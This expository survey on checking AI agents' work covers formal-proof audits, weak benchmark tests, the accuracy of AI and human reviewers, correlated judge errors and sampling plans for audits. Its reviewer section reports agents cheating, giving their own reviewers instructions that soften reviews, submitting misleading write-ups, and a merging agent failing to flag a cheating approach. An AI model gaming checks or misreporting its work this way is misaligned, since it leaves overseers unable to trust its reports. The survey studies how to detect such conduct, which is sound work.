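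Eigner and colleagues illustrate the tool stage with two claims. All three tools proved the first, that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n. The second is that the largest value of x·e⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The exact maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the agent split the claim into two readings, one that the maximum is exactly 0.37 and one that it rounds to 0.37. MATLAB found the right value but couldn't prove that it was the maximum. Lean and the Wolfram Language refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one, but only the author can decide which to keep.

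The procedure remains a proposal. They didn't run the audit itself on this example, and they haven't measured how many mismatches it finds or how much human time it takes. The same AI model wrote both the versions for all three tools and the back-translations, so it could repeat one misreading in all three versions. They suggest having a different model or a person repeat the audit on a sample.

### How well an automatic comparison works

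Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on a larger scale in *FYAN*. Their system, Fyan, translates whole mathematical documents into Lean and audits each formal statement before trying to prove it.

A language model breaks the original statement into its objects, conditions and conclusions, with quotations from the source, before it sees any Lean code. It then pairs these pieces with those of the Lean statement. If the source requires x > 0 and x < 1, and the Lean version contains only x > 0, the second condition has no match and counts as an omission. The model describes each pair, but a fixed program turns the descriptions into grades from 0 to 3. The whole statement gets the lowest grade of any piece, so good matches elsewhere can't make up for a bad one. By default, Fyan sends back anything below 2 for repair.

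They tested the audit on 300 pairs of original and formal statements, half of which experts had labelled as mismatched. For comparison, they asked the same language model directly whether each pair matched. They later relabelled all the pairs by a single standard, which raised the number of mismatches from 150 to 206.

| | Direct question | Fyan |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, original labels | 82.0% | 87.3% |
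| Precision, original labels | 93.9% | 77.1% |
| Recall, new labels | 63.6% | 77.7% |

On the original labels, Fyan missed 19 mismatches instead of 27, but raised 39 false alarms instead of 8. The recall figures on the new labels imply that about 29 of those 39 alarms were justified. But the original labels are the more independent test, because Zhao and colleagues produced the new ones themselves.

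Zhao and colleagues consider the extra false alarms worthwhile because a false alarm leads to another round of translation, whereas later theorems may build on a missed mismatch. Still, by the new labels, Fyan missed more than a fifth of the mismatches.

In a separate test, Fyan proved 86 of 143 theorems, compared with 69 for a general-purpose agent system using the same model. That test supplied the formal statements, so it measured how well Fyan finds proofs, not how faithfully it translates.

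### Software tests that accept unfinished work

When an agent writes software, the claim is usually that it has completed a task, but the check is whether its code passes a set of tests. The tests can be stricter or more lenient than the task. SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix faults in real software, has had both problems. When 93 developers reviewed 1,699 of its tasks, they flagged 61.1% because the tests could reject valid solutions. Reviewers kept 500 tasks for a version called SWE-bench Verified, but 26 of those still had tests that accepted wrong solutions.

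In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a system that writes tests for agents' work. To judge its tests, they needed official tests they could trust, so they first checked those of existing benchmarks. They used near misses, which are correct solutions with something small removed or damaged. On SWE-bench Verified, they deleted one added line from the reference solution. On benchmarks where agents work at a command line, they cut the reference script short or corrupted one of its output files.

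Suppose a task is to make the customer-message program return "none" for an empty message, including one that contains only spaces. The reference solution has a line that removes spaces before checking whether the message is empty. If the official tests include a message with no characters but none made of spaces, the solution still passes with that line deleted. The test results are correct, but they don't show whether the program handles messages that contain only spaces.

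Zhang and colleagues kept a task only if its official tests passed several checks, which varied by benchmark. The tests had to accept the reference solution, tell good attempts from bad ones and give the same verdicts in three runs. Removing any one check from the tests had to change the verdict on at least one attempt. A person examined every unexpected verdict, since a solution can still be right after losing a redundant line. These were the tasks used in the evaluation:

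| Benchmark | Tasks | Attempts | Agreement of Veritas with official tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 58 | 166 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | 435 | 0.72 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 189 | 0.47 |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 39 | 219 | 0.55 |

The paper reports that the process exposed defects in the official tests of six benchmarks. The number of remaining tasks doesn't give a defect rate, because the paper also excludes tasks whose reference solution failed to run on the system used.

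In the last column, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance agreement. Veritas agreed with the official tests more often than did seven general-purpose agent systems using the same model, but its scores on the two command-line benchmarks were modest. Those two benchmarks are the fairer test, because Zhang and colleagues designed Veritas using tasks from the other two. When the generated tests were wrong, they mostly rejected correct work.

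When the database can show what an agent did, Veritas also requires the test to compare the database's contents before and after the agent's work, and the agent's own account can't override the result. A test that only read the agent's messages would accept a claim to have cancelled a booking even if the agent hadn't done so.

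## How reliable AI and human reviewers are

Tests and tracing programs cannot check every claim, so many are left to a reviewer, who may be a person or an AI model. Both kinds of reviewer make errors. Researchers often measure a reviewer's recall by planting known errors in a document and counting how many the reviewer finds, and precision by checking whether the reviewer's objections are justified.

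Without these figures, "no problems found" is hard to interpret. If a report contains one error and the reviewer's recall is 60%, the reviewer has a 40% chance of missing it.

### Mistakes in published AI papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) measured both figures for a checker built on GPT-5. One copy of the model reads a paper and lists objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, calculations or table entries. A second copy removes apparent false alarms from the list and marks the mistakes that could change a result or mislead readers. Neither copy comments on novelty, experimental design or style.

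The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper in 2,500 papers from the AI conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. It flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers. Just over half of the flagged mistakes were in the mathematics.

To measure precision, they examined all 316 mistakes that the checker had flagged in 60 of the papers, and confirmed 263 of them (83.2%). To measure recall, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60.0% of them, ranging from 53.8% of wrong cross-references to 66.7% of mathematical errors. These rates allow a rough correction of the average count:

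4.66 × 0.832 / 0.600 ≈ 6.5 mistakes per paper

The correction assumes that both rates hold for all 2,500 papers, but they may not. The 60 papers all had at least one flagged mistake that looked serious, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

Most of the mistakes are minor, but the checker marked at least one as potentially serious in about 24% of the ICLR papers, 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 36% of the TMLR papers. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, human reviewers considered 86 serious and the checker considered 76 serious. Both considered the same 62 serious.

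The ICLR papers from 2018 are the best baseline for human work because they predate ChatGPT by years. They averaged 4.1 flagged mistakes. By 2025 the average was 5.2 at ICLR, and at NeurIPS it rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. An AI-generated paper with four or five such mistakes is therefore no worse than a typical published one in this respect. But the checker uses only the paper, so it can't verify that the experiments took place as described.

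### What the reviewer gets to see

A reviewer who has only the text can find contradictions within it and conflicts with general knowledge. In one paper, an AI checker noticed that a dataset described as having 30 million pairs really has about 0.3 million. It had no search tool, so it must have learned the correct size in training.

Knowledge of this kind doesn't help a reviewer catch the faulty scoring script in the customer-message example, which counted 200 messages as correct although the model had returned no category for them. The arithmetic in the summary is right and the result is plausible, so a careful reader would accept it. AI reviews of conference submissions likewise missed most of the fabrications that FabScore found by comparing papers with their code.

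Work other than text can also look better than it is. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows a bathroom design that GPT-5.5 delivered for a freelance job. The attractive picture came from an image generator, while the 3D model was misshapen and had no textures. The Decoder points out that catching this requires opening the model and inspecting its geometry. The center has built an AI judge that opens the files in real applications, but the center still considers human judges necessary.

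Even a reviewer with access to everything may rely on the author's account. Greenblatt describes this in the Redwood Research essay on apparent success, which rests mainly on one person's experience. Greenblatt had a separate copy of the model review an agent's work and told it not to trust existing write-ups. This gave a reasonable picture in straightforward cases, but four problems kept coming up:

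- Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to milder reviews.
- Write-ups sometimes convinced reviewers of a success that hadn't happened, occasionally even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that exact kind of cheating.
- A reviewer's rating could be a poor guide to real progress, because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better.
- Reviewers missed cheating much more often if nobody told them to look for it and what kind to expect.

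In one case, Greenblatt had several agents work on the same problem in parallel and asked another to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach was blatantly cheating, which made its results look much better. The merging agent didn't clearly point this out, and Greenblatt spent time tuning the combined version. When asked directly, the merging agent immediately confirmed the cheating.

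Experiments support part of this account. The AI critic described earlier, which reviewed agents' planned actions, barely reduced their errors when it saw only what the agents had seen. The experiments didn't test how often a persuasive write-up misleads a reviewer who could also open the files, so the evidence for that still comes from practical experience.

### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

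Adding a second reviewer helps less if both tend to miss the same errors. Let m be the probability that each reviewer misses an error, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if they miss errors independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. The probability that both miss an error is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

Two reviewers who each miss 40% of errors will both miss 16% of them if their misses are independent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they will both miss 28%, and with a correlation of 1 the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

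Larger panels have the same problem. If n judges score a piece of work and their errors have correlation ρ, the average of their scores is only as precise as the average from

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. At a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no panel, however large, is worth more than two.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows how shared mistakes distort grading. A judge model graded other models' answers against its own, so it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, and sometimes those of models from the judge's provider. The paper recommends measuring the judge's error rate separately for each model it grades, using questions with known answers.

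Changing the type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort. More expensive versions of the judges also had correlated errors. The cause could be shared training, overly literal reading or unwritten grading conventions. Some of the "errors" may also be cases where human graders disagree.

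Mistakes that several models share are hard to detect without known answers. An auditor can ask a model whether a claim is true and then whether its opposite is true, because a yes to both reveals an error. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that models that share a mistake and answer consistently produce no contradiction. Methods that estimate accuracy from how often models agree usually assume that errors are independent, so they also fail when models share mistakes.

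### Preference for their own output

An AI judge may also favour its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and they preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch's tasks include graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

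This finding may arise because the models recognise their own work, prefer AI-generated work in general, or cannot tell which version is better. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) supports the second explanation. It reports that models share a preference for AI-written text but show no detectable extra preference for their own. By contrast, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that AI judges favour their own answers even when grading against a list of criteria. This effect was strongest when the judge recognised the answer as its own.

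Some earlier studies exaggerated self-preference because they didn't allow for uncertainty. A judge that can't tell which of two answers is right has to guess, and will sometimes pick its own wrong answer. This is evidence of self-preference only if the judge picks its own wrong answers more often than comparable wrong answers from other models. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this in reproductions of four well-known studies. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference they had measured, and half of the reported values were no longer statistically significant.

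AI reviewers probably still favor their own answers somewhat, but for someone checking claims, the larger problem seems to be that models make the same mistakes. Using another company's model as the reviewer avoids the bias toward its own answers, but not a general bias toward AI-written text.

### How accurate experts are

Human experts are the usual standard for judging AI reviewers, but they make many mistakes too. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had PhD students check AI-generated research reports in their own specialities. Each student had published at least one peer-reviewed paper in the field as first author, wrote the research questions, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The main test used 15 reports, which at three reports each implies only five students.

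The students judged 621 claims, including 143 hidden test claims with known answers. Of the test claims, 23 were true and 120 were sentences from the reports that the researchers had altered to contain an error. The altered sentences read as smoothly as the originals. In one, the researchers swapped the author names on two cited findings. In another, they changed a personality trait from "among the factors" behind better listening scores to the "primary factor".

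Without AI help, the students judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, although they reported high confidence. At most 23 of their 56 mistakes could have been true claims they rejected, so they accepted at least 33 of the 120 false claims. Bad test questions don't explain the result, because the students agreed with 99.3% of the intended answers when they later saw how the researchers had made the hidden claims.

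Huang and colleagues then tried a procedure called audit-then-score, in which labels can change when an agent presents better evidence:

1. An agent judges every claim and compares its verdicts with the current labels.
2. Where they differ, it submits its verdict with evidence and reasons.
3. The expert compares the agent's reasons with those behind the current label, and changes the label only if the agent's case is stronger.
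4. The agent receives its score only after the labels have been updated.

They repeated this with three increasingly capable agents. The second and third used DeepFact-Eval, a checking system the researchers had built:

| Round | Agent | Accuracy on hidden claims | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
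| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | about 86% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The three audits together took about half as much time as the original labelling. Skipping some disputes saves time at first but slows the improvement. In a simulation, accuracy after three rounds reached 76.2% when the experts examined a random quarter of the disputes in each round, and 89.5% when they examined three quarters.

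The study has no comparison group that rechecked the claims without an agent, so part of the gain could come from spending more time on them. Also, anyone who rejected all the hidden claims would have scored 84%, so the result shows that experts got better at finding planted errors but shows less about false alarms.

The procedure can also bias the labels towards the agent's way of reasoning. This may have raised DeepFact-Eval's score of 83.4% with GPT-4.1, because DeepFact-Eval had helped to revise the labels. Huang and colleagues recognise the general risk, and plan to have experts recheck the benchmark whenever agents have changed more than 5% of its verdicts.

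### When people accept a wrong verdict

The first audit also shows how the experts reacted to an agent that was often wrong. Applied to the 143 hidden claims, the published percentages give these counts:

| Expert at first | Agent | Claims | Expert right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

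When the agent was wrong and the expert had been right, the expert switched to the agent's view on 4 of 23 claims (17%). When the agent was right and the expert had been wrong, the expert did not switch on 8 of 40 (20%). These experts were about as likely to trust the agent too little as too much. Experts working with the agent were right on 80.4% of the claims, compared with 60.8% for the experts alone and 72.7% for the agent alone.

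These conditions discouraged blind trust. The experts knew that both they and the agent could be wrong, and they had to pass a hidden test to get full pay. A manager reading a polished report has no such warning or incentive and may well accept more errors.

The last row shows the 16 claims that the expert and the agent had both misjudged. Because they agreed, the procedure gave the expert no reason to look again unless a later agent disagreed.

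People defer to one another as well. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that second reviewers with a slightly different speciality often adopted the first reviewer's verdict, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. Reviewers also became less attentive as they worked through long reports.

### Reviewing with the full research record

An expert with an hour to check an agent's project can't read all its code and logs. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves its state after every step and keeps each version of its code. An audit agent that took no part in the research can search these records and answer a scientist's questions about them.

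To test the audit agent, they took 50 claims from a report on classifying stars whose brightness varies, and used an AI model to falsify 25 of them. Some changes inflated a number, while others removed a limitation or claimed a validation that hadn't taken place. They repeated this with five different selections. The auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to identify the falsified claims. Its score, F1, combines precision P and recall R:

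F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Flagging all 50 claims would give a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.667. The auditor scored 0.965 with the research record and 0.268 with only the report. The model was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the evidence it had.

How the records are organised matters too. The auditors did worse on the records of two other research systems. In one, only three of six auditors discovered that a coverage of 44.3% had become 58.7% in the report. Discovering this required following a reference from a summary to another file. In the other, the agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it, and all three auditors missed that the report no longer mentioned this serious weakness. The evidence was in the records but scattered across separate experiments.

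Every falsified claim in this test contradicts the record, which makes errors easier to find than in a real audit, where the record can contain the same mistake as the report. Queen and colleagues therefore stress that they measured how well auditors find errors in a record, not whether the science is correct.

They also ran a small study in which eight people received the same AI-generated paper, containing 36 planted errors, and had an hour to find mistakes. Four received the paper and its code and weren't allowed to use AI. The other four also received the research record and an audit agent.

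| | Paper and code | With record and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported by the group | 21 | 33 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 | 14 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The abstract describes this as 14 times more valid errors. That ratio is fragile because the code-only group found only one planted error in total. If it had found two, the ratio would have been 7. The reports that matched no planted error weren't necessarily wrong, since the paper may have contained other mistakes.

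A study of eight people can reveal a very large difference but can't measure it precisely. Eight people can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, two of which separate the four best reviewers from the four worst. Even if everyone with an audit agent had done better than everyone without one, a split that clear would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

The study also can't show whether the AI help or the extra records caused the difference, because one group had both and the other had neither. A third group with the paper, the code and an ordinary AI assistant would help separate the two effects.

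The most useful result may be that both groups missed most of the planted errors. The average participant found about 10% of them with an audit agent and less than 1% without one. Queen and colleagues had removed the easy errors, so the rates would be higher for a typical mix. Still, even with good tools, someone who reviews a long AI-generated paper for an hour can miss most of its subtler errors.

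### What makes a second reviewer informative

A second reviewer adds most when it can find errors that the first can't. The best-supported way to do this is to give the second reviewer different evidence, as the jump from 0.268 to 0.965 shows. Similarly, when Huang and colleagues had agents audit each other, a weaker agent auditing a stronger one did about as well as the reverse, apparently because the evidence the two had collected mattered more than which of them made the final decision.

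Combining checkers that use different methods also helps. Requiring a tracing program and an AI verifier to agree on a reported number eliminated nearly all of the program's wrong certifications. The program compares digits and labels by a fixed rule, while the verifier interprets the sentence, so they are less likely to fail on the same number. But requiring agreement can block correct decisions. When Huang and colleagues changed a label only if both the expert and an AI auditor approved, accuracy improved slightly in the second round but fell from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third.

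The evidence for naming likely faults in a reviewer's instructions is weaker. It is mainly Greenblatt's experience that reviewers find cheating more often when they know what kind to look for. Such instructions can also cause false alarms. When Greenblatt asked an agent to look for issues in work that had none, it took the request as a hint that there was one and repeatedly asked where it was. A reviewer should therefore have to show evidence for each fault and be free to report that it found no faults.

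For the customer-message report, a second model that reads the same summary will probably approve it again. If a reviewer is given the scoring script and asked what happens when the model returns no category, it has a good chance of finding the 200 messages the script wrongly counted as correct.

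## How many claims to check and which ones

Suppose an agent hands in a report with 40 claims, 2 of which are wrong, and a reviewer has time to check 5. The reviewer picks the 5 at random and judges each of them correctly. The report passes if none of the 5 is wrong, and the chance of that is

C(38, 5) / C(40, 5) ≈ 0.76

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The numerator counts the samples that avoid both errors, and the denominator counts all possible samples. The faulty report passes about three times out of four.

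The reviewer doesn't know that the report is faulty, and has to decide how far to trust it after it passes. This depends partly on how common faulty reports are. Suppose half of the agent's reports have no errors and the other half have 2 errors each. Of 200 such reports, all 100 error-free ones pass, and so do about 76 of the faulty ones. A report that passes therefore has a probability of 100/176, or about 0.57, of being error-free, which is only slightly higher than the 0.50 before the five checks.

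Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, call this probability the predictive value of a pass and give general formulas for it. Let n be the number of claims in a document, f the number of errors in a faulty one, and p the probability that a document is error-free before anyone checks it. The audit budget b is the number of claims the reviewer can check. A faulty document passes with probability

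q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

and the predictive value of a pass is

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

The starting probability p matters a lot. In the benchmark of fifteen open research problems, only 21 of 135 submissions (16%) passed the integrity check. If 16% of an agent's reports were error-free and the rest each had 2 errors among 40 claims, checking five claims in a report and finding no errors would raise the probability that the report is error-free to only 20%.

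The predictive value needed depends on the stakes. If accepting a sound document gains V and accepting a faulty one loses L, accepting a document that passed is worthwhile on average only if the predictive value is at least L/(V + L). If L is four times V, the threshold is 0.8.

### Why a pass means less for a longer document

Adding correct claims to a faulty document makes it more likely to pass. When the reviewer draws five claims one at a time from the 40-claim report, the first is correct with probability 38/40. If it is, the second is correct with probability 37/39, and so on. Each additional correct claim in the report adds 1 to the top and bottom of every fraction, which moves a fraction below 1 closer to 1. With 40 more correct claims, 38/40 becomes 78/80. All five fractions rise, so their product, the chance of missing both errors, rises too. An error-free document passes at any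 length, so the extra passes all go to faulty documents, and a pass is weaker evidence when documents are longer.

Bańka and Chudziak tested this on artificial documents assembled from claims in FEVER and FEVEROUS, a similar collection whose evidence includes tables. Reliable documents contained only supported claims, while unreliable ones also contained 1, 2 or 5 claims that the evidence refuted or didn't settle. For each combination of settings, they built 1,000 documents of each kind and simulated 20 audits of every document.

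When 5 claims were checked per document and each unreliable document contained 2 bad claims, lengthening the FEVEROUS documents from 10 to 80 claims raised the share of unreliable documents that passed from 22% to 88%. The share of passing documents that were reliable fell from 82% to 53%, and the results on FEVER were almost identical. When bad claims made up 20% of each unreliable document at every length, the share of passing documents that were reliable fell only from 82% to 76%.

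The simulated reviewer looked up the correct label of each sampled claim, so the wording of the claims couldn't affect the outcome. The close match with the formulas confirms the arithmetic, but it doesn't show how well partial checks work on real AI-generated documents.

### How many checks a target requires

A reviewer can also start from a target and calculate the budget. These are the values for documents that have an even chance of being error-free and otherwise contain 2 errors:

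| Claims in the document | Predictive value after 5 checks | Checks needed for 0.8 | Checks needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 0.57 | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 0.53 | 40 | 53 |

To reach a predictive value of 0.8, the reviewer has to check about half of the claims, however long the document is. If the reviewer checks b of n claims, each error has a 1 − b/n chance of going unchecked, so the chance that both do is about (1 − b/n)². At even odds, this chance can be at most 0.25, so the reviewer can leave out no more than about half of the claims.

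The fewer errors a faulty document contains, the more claims a reviewer has to check to rule them out. In an 80-claim document, the reviewer needs 19 checks if faulty documents contain 5 errors, 40 if they contain 2, and 60 if they contain only 1. Reviewers seldom know the number of errors in advance, so it's safer to plan for few. Bańka and Chudziak recommend increasing the number of checks with the number of claims or limiting the length of the output.

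Manufacturers use the same arithmetic in acceptance sampling, where an inspector tests a random sample and then accepts or rejects the whole batch. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, the US military first used the method for bullets in the Second World War, because testing every bullet would have left none to ship.

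The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives a formula for the probability of accepting a batch. This probability is the same as q if the inspector allows no defects in the sample, but the inspector can also allow some. One plan in the chapter takes 51 items from a batch of 500 and accepts the batch if at most 5 are defective. It accepts about 96% of batches with 5% defective items and about 20% of batches with 15%. A factory may be able to work with a batch with 5% bad bolts, but a 40-claim report with the same error rate has 2 wrong claims, and one of them may be the main result.

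The chapter also describes testing every remaining item in a rejected batch and replacing the defective ones. A reviewer who did this with the 40-claim report would make 13 checks on average, 5 when the sample is clean and 40 when it isn't. But 76% of the time, the sample is clean and both errors stay in the report.

### Reviewers who overlook errors

Bańka and Chudziak assume that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. Real reviewers don't, and a GPT-5 checker, for example, found only 60% of the errors planted in research papers. The following calculation is not in their paper. It extends the 80-claim case, with 2 errors and 40 checks, to a reviewer who notices each sampled error with a probability of 60%, independently of the other:

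| Errors in the sample | Probability | Chance of noticing none | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.247 | 1 | 0.247 |
| 1 | 0.506 | 0.4 | 0.203 |
| 2 | 0.247 | 0.16 | 0.039 |

The products add up to 0.489, so the faulty document now passes almost half the time instead of a quarter of the time. If faulty and sound documents are equally likely, the probability that a passing document is sound falls from about 0.80 to about 0.67.

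This reviewer would have to check 67 of the 80 claims to get back to 0.8. Checking all 80 would give only 0.86, so reaching 0.9 would require a better reviewer or a second one who finds different errors.

Financial auditors call this nonsampling risk. The US standard on audit sampling, PCAOB's *AS 2315*, warns that an auditor may fail to recognise misstatements in the documents examined, which would make the procedure ineffective even if the auditor examined every item. (The PCAOB oversees the auditors of US listed companies.)

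Inspectors can also reject good items, as *Signal detection for human error correction in quality control* points out. Suppose the reviewer wrongly flags 2% of correct claims. This hardly changes the predictive value of a pass, because error-free and faulty documents both pass less often. But after 40 checks, 55% of the error-free documents have failed, and somebody has to examine the flags to learn they were wrong.

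### Estimating an error rate

A company that receives thousands of claims from its agents every month may want to know how common errors are rather than find every one. It can estimate this from a fairly small random sample.

If a share r of all claims is wrong, a random sample of n claims contains no errors with probability (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives the rule of three, r ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the company checks 60 random claims and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that at most about 5% of all claims are wrong.

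Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. If a surgeon has operated on 60 patients without a certain complication, the risk of that complication could still be 5%. The PCAOB standard uses the same numbers in an example about testing a company's internal controls. If the auditor can tolerate a failure rate of 5% and finds no failures in 60 items, the risk that the true rate is higher may be acceptably low, but if the auditor finds two or more failures, that risk may be unacceptably high.

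The standard also notes that population size has virtually no effect on the sample size unless the population is very small. The budgets in the table above grow with document length because the number of errors there is fixed. Two errors are 20% of 10 claims but only 2.5% of 80, so the reviewer of a longer document is looking for something rarer. With a fixed error limit of 5%, 60 checks are enough for 600 claims or for 60,000, but the limit allows 30 errors in the first case and 3,000 in the second.

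A clean sample can therefore leave room for many errors. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey of how researchers design tests for language models, discarded 980,323 records at one screening stage. The author reviewed 200 of them and found none that belonged in the survey. If those 200 were a simple random sample, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5% wrongly discarded, or about 14,700 records. The final collection has 14,767, so this check alone can't rule out that the screening missed about half of the relevant records. The limit is only approximate because the study drew its samples within groups and doesn't estimate a rate for the whole population.

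The rule of three also assumes that the reviewer draws each claim separately from the whole collection. Errors often cluster, for example when one faulty script affects every accuracy figure in a report. Suppose the reviewer picks 12 reports and checks 5 claims in each. Claims from the same report tend to be right or wrong together, so the 60 claims contain less information than 60 separate draws. As with judges whose errors are correlated, statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims per report and ρ is the correlation between claims in the same report. *Assessing the burden of dengue among household members in Alaminos, Laguna* uses the formula for people who live together. With 5 claims per report and a correlation of 0.25, the design effect is 2, so the 60 claims count as only 30 and the upper limit rises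 from about 5% to about 10%. Huang and colleagues had PhD students check AI-generated research reports and, for the same reason, treated whole reports as the independent units when calculating the uncertainty of their results.

A high average can also hide poor results in some categories. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) examines an AI system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The paper's auditing method uses earlier results to decide what to check next, and over time it focused on the categories with the most errors.

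### Which claims to check first

A purely random sample is as likely to include a wrong page number as a wrong main result. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should examine every item for which they can't justify accepting the risk of sampling, such as one whose error alone could exceed the tolerable misstatement. They then sample the rest, and can often use a smaller sample if they first group similar items.

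Suppose a reviewer can check 10 of 40 claims, and the conclusion depends on 5 of them. Checking those 5 and a random 5 of the others will catch any error in the key claims, provided the reviewer recognises it. A random sample of 10 from the whole report would leave any particular key claim unchecked 75% of the time. The combined plan is worse at finding errors elsewhere. If two of the other 35 claims are wrong, it misses both 73% of the time, compared with 56% for the fully random sample.

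Checking some claims at random is still worthwhile, because an agent may be more careful with its headline figures than with the rest, as Claude Opus 5.5 may have been in the benchmark. When that happens, correct key claims are weak evidence that the others are correct.

The reviewer can rank possible checks by the loss that each one prevents per minute, which is the chance of an error times the damage it would do, divided by the time the check takes. Here are some invented estimates for the customer-message report, assuming that each check finds the error if there is one:

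| Check | Chance of an error | Damage if missed | Minutes | Loss prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the 91.4% in the log of the right run? | 10% | $20,000 | 5 | $400 |
| Does the scoring script handle missing categories correctly? | 5% | $20,000 | 20 | $50 |
| Does Okafor's study contain the stated finding? | 30% | $500 | 10 | $15 |
| Does a new training run give a similar score? | 3% | $20,000 | 60 | $10 |

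The citation is the claim most likely to be wrong, but it ranks third because little depends on it. These estimates are rough, but the reviewer only needs the order, and past results can improve them. In 1942, Harold Dodge, whom NIST credits with popularising acceptance sampling, described a system that inspects important characteristics more strictly and relaxes inspection when earlier results were good.

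Huang and colleagues' reports contained hundreds of claims, so they used a similar procedure but did not consider the effort needed to check each claim. They rated each claim's importance from 1 to 5, where 5 means that the report's main argument would fail without it. Their example quotas take 40% of the sample from level 5, 35% from level 4, 20% from level 3, 5% from level 2 and none from level 1. A sample of 40 would include 16 claims from level 5, 14 from level 4, 8 from level 3 and 2 from level 2. Within each level, they were more likely to select claims that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful.

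A sample chosen this way can't be used directly to estimate an error rate. In Huang and colleagues' test set, 27% of the claims that the researchers hadn't altered or planted were unsupported. The share in the full reports was probably lower, because the procedure favoured doubtful claims. To estimate the total, an auditor should scale up only the errors from the random part, as the PCAOB standard prescribes, and then add the errors from the items examined in full. Suppose the 5 key claims contain 1 error, and a random 7 of the other 35 also contain 1. Scaling up gives 5 errors among the 35, so the estimate for the whole report is 6.

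Two further rules from financial auditing apply to AI-generated reports. Sampling recorded items can't reveal omitted ones, so to find experiments missing from a report, the reviewer has to sample runs from the plan or the logs and look for each one in the report. And if the evidence for a sampled claim is missing, the reviewer shouldn't replace that claim with one that is easier to check. In tests of controls, an item that the auditor can't check ordinarily counts as a failure under the PCAOB standard.

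### What checking costs

Recent papers treat verification cost as a quantity to measure. Qian and Ge divide it into three parts. Representation cost is the effort of making a document checkable, for example by linking each number to its log entry. Checking cost is the time and computing power the checks take. Trust cost is the effort of finding out how reliable the checks are, for example by measuring an AI judge's error rate. Qian and Ge propose reporting each cost separately alongside a system's accuracy, because the three needn't share a unit.

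In the invented case of an outdated baseline, comparing the files takes about three seconds and reveals the fault, while a rerun takes about 40 minutes on a graphics processor and misses it. The reviewer should therefore do the quick checks first, even if a rerun seems more thorough.

An author writes a document once, but each reviewer has to repeat the work of checking it. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, attributes much of this repeated work to prose. An author knows which evidence and assumptions each claim depends on, but the finished text includes only part of this, so each reviewer has to reconstruct the rest. Ma proposes that authors also publish a "blueprint", a graph that links claims to their evidence, assumptions and definitions. If a blueprint took the author three hours and saved each reviewer one hour, it would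 save seven hours overall with ten reviewers but lose two hours with only one.

Human checking is slow. Huang and colleagues needed more than 400 expert-hours for a benchmark of 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim over all rounds of checking. At that rate, checking 40 of the 80 claims in a document would take about 17 hours.

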